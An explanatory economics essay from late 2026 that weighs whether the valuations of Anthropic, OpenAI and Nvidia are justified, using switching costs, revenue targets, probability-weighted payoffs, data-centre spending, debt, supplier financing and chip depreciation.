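Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, doubts that model developers can keep their customers. He explained why in a November 2026 conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*. Google ended up with about 90% of the search market, and nearly everyone needed Facebook because everyone else was on it. Furman doesn't see AI users being drawn to a single product in the same way, because one person can use Claude and another ChatGPT and both work fine. A user who complains to Claude about the cost can also get instructions for moving to ChatGPT.

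He also argued that older models are good enough for most purposes. If cars improved from 200 miles an hour to 1,000, racing drivers would want the new ones, but most people would be happy with the old ones.

That is probably true of most uses, but not necessarily of most spending. Suppose 90 customers each pay $1,000 a year for an older model, and ten with harder problems each pay $50,000 for the best one. Those ten provide about 85% of the revenue. Programming may be a market like this, since Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code users' gains rose sharply when a stronger model arrived.

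Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen Furman's argument. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to one, so its price can't stay far above the cost of running it. When DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Five months later, OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor, o3, by 80%. Competition was probably one reason, though cheaper ways of running the model may have been another.

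The main reply to Furman is that businesses find it harder to switch models than individuals do. A company may connect a model to its databases, test it on thousands of its own cases, get approval from its lawyers and train staff to work with it. Suppose it pays $1 million a year for the model, a rival supplier offers an equally good one for $800,000, and switching would cost $500,000. The savings would take two and a half years to cover that cost, and by then both models would be out of date. So the company may well stay, and its supplier can charge more than the rival does.

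So far, few firms seem to be this committed, since most of those with AI use it for only a few business functions. Coding agents may also make switching easier, because they can rewrite the software that connects a company to its model. Switching costs also don't protect a supplier from competition for new customers. If developers expect customers to stay for years, they will offer large discounts to win them, which gives up part of the later profit.

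Furman is cautious about calling AI a bubble. In April 2017 he thought Tesla's shares were absurdly expensive, and they have since risen about 2,000%. He pointed out that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. If a company had a 5% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worthless, $500 billion would be a fair price for it.

The prices that established business customers pay would help show who is right about switching costs. If a rival offers an equally good model for much less and these customers keep paying the old price, switching costs are protecting the supplier's profits. If the supplier has to match the rival's price, most of the benefit will go to its customers.

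## Whether AI valuations reflect durable value

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, according to ABC News. Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reports that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November. By 3 December they were trading at about $120, giving the company a value of roughly $2.2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

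Anthropic's value rose by almost $700 billion in those last nine days. Its prospects can hardly have improved that much so quickly, so no single day's price is a reliable guide to what the company is worth. It is more useful to work out what would have to happen for investors to earn a reasonable return.

### What the companies earn

*The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from a few hundred million dollars to $12 billion in 18 months. Revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion.

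Anthropic's losses are harder to interpret. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran examined its prospectus in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026). The company reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge for investors' right to convert bonds into shares. Computing costs, its largest expense, fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and, according to Rijo, an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

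Anthropic has also promised to buy $795 billion of computing over ten years, and Bernstein and Cummings report that it can't easily cancel $516 billion of this. Parekh cites a higher total of nearly $900 billion.

OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualised revenue at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the fourth quarter. OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

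Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. The table compares the three companies' values with their revenue at the latest pace.

| Company | Value | Yearly revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, mid-November | $3.6 trillion | $463 billion | 8 |
| Anthropic, at listing | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, 3 December | $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | 32 |
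| OpenAI, valuation sought | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

Nvidia also made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. At that pace, its shares cost about 14 times its yearly profit. Bernstein and Cummings put the average for large American technology companies at 21.3 times expected profit. Investors seem to doubt that Nvidia's profits will last, whereas Anthropic's valuation depends on profits it has yet to make.

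Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from a few companies that build data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
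| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include spending abroad and on things like Amazon's warehouses, but most of the increase is for AI. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

Technology shares fell sharply during the autumn. According to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026), Google's parent company lost half a trillion dollars of value in one day in October after its search advertising grew more slowly than investors had expected. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, was briefly down 20%. On 4 December Nvidia fell another 7.8%. Part of that drop had little to do with demand for AI, since senators had just questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that may have reached China, and a news report said the company would file its quarterly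 accounts late.

### From a share price to a revenue target

Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden on economics, and Ryan Cummings calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need in 2031 to justify a price of $2 trillion, which was the top of the range investors were discussing in October. Their method has three steps:

1. Investors want to earn 10% a year. After five years, $2 trillion has to become $2 trillion × 1.1⁵, or $3.22 trillion.
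2. If Anthropic's shares then cost 21.3 times its yearly profit, like other large technology companies' shares today, it needs a profit of $151 billion.
3. If it keeps 30% of its revenue before tax and pays 21% of that in tax, it keeps 23.7% after tax. To make $151 billion, it needs $638 billion of revenue.

Bernstein and Cummings published a figure of $519 billion, which doesn't follow from these inputs. They may have left out the tax, because dividing the profit by 30% instead of 23.7% gives $504 billion, though that is still $15 billion below their figure. They also wrote that $251 billion would be half of the revenue required, which fits $504 billion better than $519 billion or $638 billion.

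The correction strengthens the argument about a $2 trillion price. But Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, and at that price the same method gives a lower figure than the published one.

| Price today | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $479 billion | 48% |
| $2.0 trillion | $638 billion | 56% |
| $2.2 trillion | $702 billion | 59% |

For comparison, Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply that Google's revenue is now about $440 billion a year.

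The answer also changes a lot with the inputs. The next table starts from the $1.5 trillion price and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | $479 billion |
| Shares cost 30 times profit in 2031 | $340 billion |
| Investors want 13% a year | $547 billion |
| The company issues 20% more shares by 2031 | $574 billion |
| Pre-tax margin of 23.9%, the median for large technology companies | $601 billion |

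The first change is reasonable if Anthropic is still growing quickly in 2031, since investors pay more for profits they expect to rise. The last three changes are at least as plausible. Growing companies often issue new shares to raise money or pay staff, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business.

Growth of 48% a year isn't absurd for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by about 42% between the second and third quarters. But Damodaran reports that growth slowed in the third quarter, as OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic ran short of computing power and some businesses switched to cheaper open models. Anthropic also gets a quarter of its revenue from its top five customers, so losing one or two would hurt.

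The profit margin is probably the harder condition to meet. Anthropic would have to go from roughly breaking even to keeping 30% of its revenue before tax, while competing with companies that sell similar models. If it reached the 2031 revenue that a $1.5 trillion price requires, and computing still took 48% of that revenue, computing would cost about $230 billion a year. Keeping 30% as profit would then leave 22% for staff, research and everything else.

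The computing contracts increase both the potential gain and the potential loss. Spread evenly over ten years, the $795 billion comes to about $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue today. If revenue reaches $479 billion, Anthropic will easily afford these payments. If it reaches only half of that, Bernstein and Cummings expect the company's value to halve, from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The loss could be larger, because the company would still owe the payments it can't cancel, so its profit would fall by more than half.

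### What a full valuation adds

Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic covers the company's path as well as its end state, whereas the reverse calculation covers only the end state. He organises the evidence from the prospectus around growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk, bases his estimate on the path he considers most likely, and invites readers to choose another.

Reinvestment matters most here. Suppose two companies will each be worth $2.4 trillion in 2031, but one must first raise $400 billion by selling new shares. Bernstein and Cummings's method treats the two companies as equal, but the shares of the one raising money should be worth less today because its new investors will own a substantial part of it by 2031.

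Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its balance sheet shows little of the investment that its growth depends on. Damodaran points out that the company discloses its future commitments, and that it will have to keep renewing this computing power as chips age. The listing and a related private sale of shares raised $119.5 billion before expenses, on top of the $114 billion of cash it already had. Anthropic can therefore absorb several years of losses, but it could not pay a decade of computing bills without much higher revenue.

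Damodaran also separates valuing a company from pricing it. Pricing means comparing it with similar companies, using figures such as annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. He expected investors to price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them. That may help explain why Anthropic's shares moved so much in their first two weeks, since a change in investors' mood can move the price a long way when everyone judges a company by what others are paying.

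He notes that Anthropic expects customers to stay because its models will become essential to their work, but that this is untested in a recession. The number of businesses spending over $1 million a year on Claude has grown from fewer than 100 to 1,900 in a year, so most are recent customers who have never had to cut their budgets while using it. Landymore reports that many businesses have already limited their spending on AI or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models.

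### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Furman told Krugman that his argument about small chances of enormous success applies to Anthropic. Investors don't have to believe that the company will probably reach $479 billion in revenue.

Suppose Anthropic will be worth either $30 trillion or nothing in ten years. Discounted at 10% a year, $30 trillion is worth $30 trillion / 1.1¹⁰ today, or $11.6 trillion. A 13% chance of that is worth $1.5 trillion.

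This reasoning is valid, and venture capitalists rely on it when they back 20 start-ups hoping that one will cover the losses on the others. But the required probability depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance needed to support $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|
| $30 trillion or nothing, 10% return | 13% |
| Same, but worth $1 trillion if it falls short | 10% |
| Same as the first row, but 30% more shares by then | 17% |
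| Same as the first row, but a 15% return | 20% |
| $10 trillion or nothing, 10% return | 39% |

A $30 trillion company would be worth about six times as much as Apple, the world's most valuable company in November. At the same margin and price-to-earnings ratio as before, it would need about $5.9 trillion in annual revenue. That is around 5% of today's world GDP and a fifth of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly planned to describe to investors. Revenue would have to grow 56% a year for ten years, the same rate that a $2 trillion valuation requires for five years.

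Furman's argument is hard to refute because either outcome fits it. If Anthropic fails, its investors can say they always expected an 87% chance of failure. Past cases don't help, since no company has ever been worth $30 trillion. A forecaster who gives a hundred different events a 13% chance each can test those forecasts by checking whether about 13 happen, but Anthropic's success or failure is a single event.

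The argument is easy to abuse for the same reason. Each percentage point of probability is worth $116 billion, and nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 15% one. The $700 billion rise between 24 November and 3 December could reflect a six-point rise in investors' guesses at the probability. Someone selling shares can also assume a larger payoff instead of a higher probability. A 1% chance of being worth $390 trillion would support a price of $1.5 trillion, although $390 trillion is more than three times the world's annual output.

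One way to make the argument more disciplined is to add up the chances that investors give to competing companies. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's target of $1.25 trillion requires an 11% chance of reaching $30 trillion, so the two prices together imply a chance of up to 24% that one of the companies becomes worth that much. Both prices could be right, but 24% is a much bolder forecast than 13%. If similar reasoning supported the prices of ten rival developers, the chances would add up to more than 100%, and at least some of the prices would have to be wrong unless several companies could reach that value.

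Investors can also set targets for the years before the payoff. On a steady path to $5.9 trillion, Anthropic's revenue would be about $166 billion a year by late 2028. If revenue were still below $100 billion then, it would have to grow by about 67% a year from that point, and a reasonable investor would greatly lower the probability they assign to the payoff.

The shareholders might also not get the money. A company that received 5% of the world's spending would attract heavy taxes and regulation, and some governments might try to take control of it. Furman says he holds nearly all his financial assets in a fund that aims to own shares in every listed company in the world, so he isn't betting on either side.

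### What the building boom implies

Share prices are one kind of evidence of what people expect. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at an investment firm, infer expectations from another kind, how much technology companies are building.

In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to the productivity of its technology. Suppose the AI industry has $1 trillion of equipment and spends $150 billion a year replacing what wears out. If its technology becomes 2.7 times as productive, it will want $2.7 trillion of equipment. Getting there in four years would take about $670 billion a year on average, including replacements. An outsider who saw spending jump from $150 billion to $670 billion could infer the productivity gain the companies expected.

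Wachter and Wachter conclude from actual spending figures that companies must expect the AI sector's productivity to rise by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that the last dollar each company invests just breaks even, an assumption they consider conservative.

In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further jump in productivity, AI adds about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8% of the economy. This growth effect falls between Korinek and colleagues' modest and substantial scenarios, in which AI raises GDP by 1.6% and 8.3%. Wachter and Wachter also consider a 50% chance a year of another equally large jump over two years. In their most dramatic case, AI adds 58 percentage points by 2030 and makes up 39% of the economy.

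These figures describe what would make the investment worthwhile, not what will happen. The same method applied to British railway building in 1847 would have correctly shown that investors expected enormous profits, but the profits didn't arrive. The managers of Amazon and Microsoft presumably know more about demand for computing than Victorian shareholders knew about demand for trains, but they could still all be wrong at once.

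Companies may also invest to avoid losing business they already have. If Google expects AI assistants to replace web search, it could rationally spend $100 billion just to keep its current profits. In the model, that spending would still be a sign of higher productivity.

This evidence is also not independent of the share prices. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's estimated spending for 2027 partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy from it. These developers can keep their promises only if their revenue grows quickly or investors keep giving them money. High share prices therefore help to cause the building boom, so citing the boom as proof that the prices are right would be circular.

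Uncertainty about how far AI will go makes shares riskier. They estimate that this raises the extra return investors require on shares by about 3 percentage points, which counts against high prices. If the required return rose from 10% to 13% as a result, Anthropic would need $547 billion of revenue in 2031 instead of $479 billion.

### The cases for and against a bubble

Nouriel Roubini, an economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, thinks people exaggerate the risk of a bubble. In *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026), he accepts that the scandals at technology companies and the ways these companies finance one another are valid concerns, but he doesn't think they make the boom unsustainable. He is optimistic mainly because he expects faster growth. In January, he predicted that AI would help raise US growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's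 *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026).

Growth like that would be good for most companies, but it wouldn't necessarily justify the current prices of AI companies. If the American economy grew by 4% a year instead of 2% for four years, it would end up about 8% larger than it otherwise would, a difference of roughly $2.6 trillion a year. If AI companies kept the share that Nordhaus estimates innovators keep, they would make between $60 billion and $180 billion a year in profit from that extra output. Anthropic alone needs $113 billion in 2031 to justify its listing price, and Nvidia already makes profits at a pace of $260 billion a year.

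This comparison is rough because AI companies sell to the whole world, can take revenue from older businesses, and may keep more of the benefit than past innovators did. But even if Roubini's forecast comes true, many shareholders could still lose money.

Bernstein, by contrast, told Krugman that AI is "probably a bubble", though he also said it is likely to raise productivity significantly. He and Cummings first suspected a bubble in 2025 because AI companies' actual and planned spending far exceeded any earnings the companies could plausibly expect. He has since become more worried because companies are now borrowing to pay for that spending.

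Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, far less than the $755 billion the five big builders are spending in 2026. But a data centre should earn money for years, so one year's construction doesn't have to pay for itself in one year of sales. The builders also use AI in their own advertising and software, and rent computing power to thousands of other businesses. Revenue still has to grow a lot, but we can't conclude from the gap that it won't.

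Krugman is less certain than Bernstein. He finds the valuations hard to understand, because the biggest spenders of the internet boom captured little of the gain. But he doesn't see the popular excitement of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sport, and most of the investors are established companies. The lack of popular excitement is weaker evidence than it seems, because although the public mood affects share prices, large companies can overbuild without it.

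### Different risks at different layers

In May 2026, before Anthropic listed, Wang and Chen assessed each layer of the industry separately and called AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw the clearest signs of a bubble in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They considered the valuations of the largest listed suppliers of chips and computing much better supported, because those companies were already earning large profits.

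Tests for a bubble are rarely conclusive because an analyst can only compare a price with her own estimate of what the company is worth. If the price is much higher, investors may be too optimistic, or she may have underestimated the company's growth or the value of products it hasn't invented yet.

Investors may keep buying even when they know that a price is too high. In the models that Wang and Chen describe, the price has two parts, one based on future profits and the other a bubble based only on the hope of selling to someone else for more. The bubble has to keep growing to be worth holding. If investors want a 10% annual return and there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble vanishes, it must grow by 37.5% in every year that it survives. Such a bubble grows fastest when investors think it is most likely to burst, so rapidly rising prices don't show that investors are confident.

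Wang and Chen's distinction between layers fits the prices in late 2026. Nvidia's shares look cheap compared with its current profits, while Anthropic's make sense only if its business becomes several times larger. But Nvidia's profits depend on its customers' budgets. If investors stopped funding model developers, the developers would rent less computing power, cloud companies would order fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares could turn out to have been expensive.

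### Debt

Technology companies at first paid for most AI data centres from their own profits, but they now also borrow heavily. In May, Rajan's *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania* (2026) cited the growing use of debt as a reason for caution. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Boom May Be Sowing Seeds of Another Financial Crisis* (2026) puts the total cost of current building plans at more than $10 trillion. The financing includes ordinary loans and bonds, money from private lenders, leases that don't yet appear on balance sheets, and guarantees that cloud companies and Nvidia give to data-centre developers.

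According to Wachter and Wachter, the leases Microsoft had signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Microsoft can afford such commitments more easily than most companies. Anthropic, for example, has a credit rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade.

Debt changes who loses money if a data centre loses value, though it doesn't change how useful the data centre is. Suppose one costs $10 billion and its value later falls to $7 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose 30% of their money. If they paid $2 billion and borrowed the rest, they lose the full $2 billion, and the lenders can lose $1 billion. When those lenders include insurers and pension funds, the losses reach people who never chose to invest in AI.

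Borrowing has also become expensive. The US government paid about 5% a year on ten-year bonds in early December, and AI developers have to pay more.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money AI companies spend comes from their suppliers, an arrangement critics call circular financing. Roubini names Nvidia as one of the suppliers that support demand for their own products in this way.

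Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a model developer, and the developer spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip company records $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, but no cash has come in from outside. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost it $3 billion for shares in the developer. This is a good deal if the developer does well, but if the developer fails, the chip company never really made the $7 billion of profit it recorded.

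Supplier finance is common in other industries. Carmakers, for example, lend to car buyers, most of whom repay. The arrangement becomes dangerous when customers can repay only if share prices keep rising. Investors would learn most from knowing how much of each company's revenue ultimately comes from people and businesses that use AI, and how much from other AI companies spending money they have raised.

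Such links also spread bad news quickly. When the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, shares in SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within a day's trading, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. But more S&P 500 companies rose than fell that day, so investors seem to have worried mainly about AI, not business in general.

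### How long the chips last

When a company buys a server, it deducts the cost from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use the machine. Accountants call this depreciation. A longer expected life makes today's profit look higher, although the company has spent the same amount of cash.

Servers may account for about two-thirds of the capital spending in 2026, or $500 billion. These purchases would reduce profits by about $83 billion a year if the servers last six years, or $167 billion a year if they last three. Those amounts cover only one year's purchases, and with the shorter lifetime companies would also have to replace the servers twice as often.

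Nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth. Nvidia keeps releasing better chips, and an old chip that uses more electricity for the same work can become uneconomic long before it breaks. But computing power is so scarce that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term supplies in one quarter, and companies that need it this badly will keep using old chips. So the chips are likely to last longest if demand stays strong. If demand fell, the owners would lose revenue and their equipment would be worth less than they had assumed, just as their debts came due.
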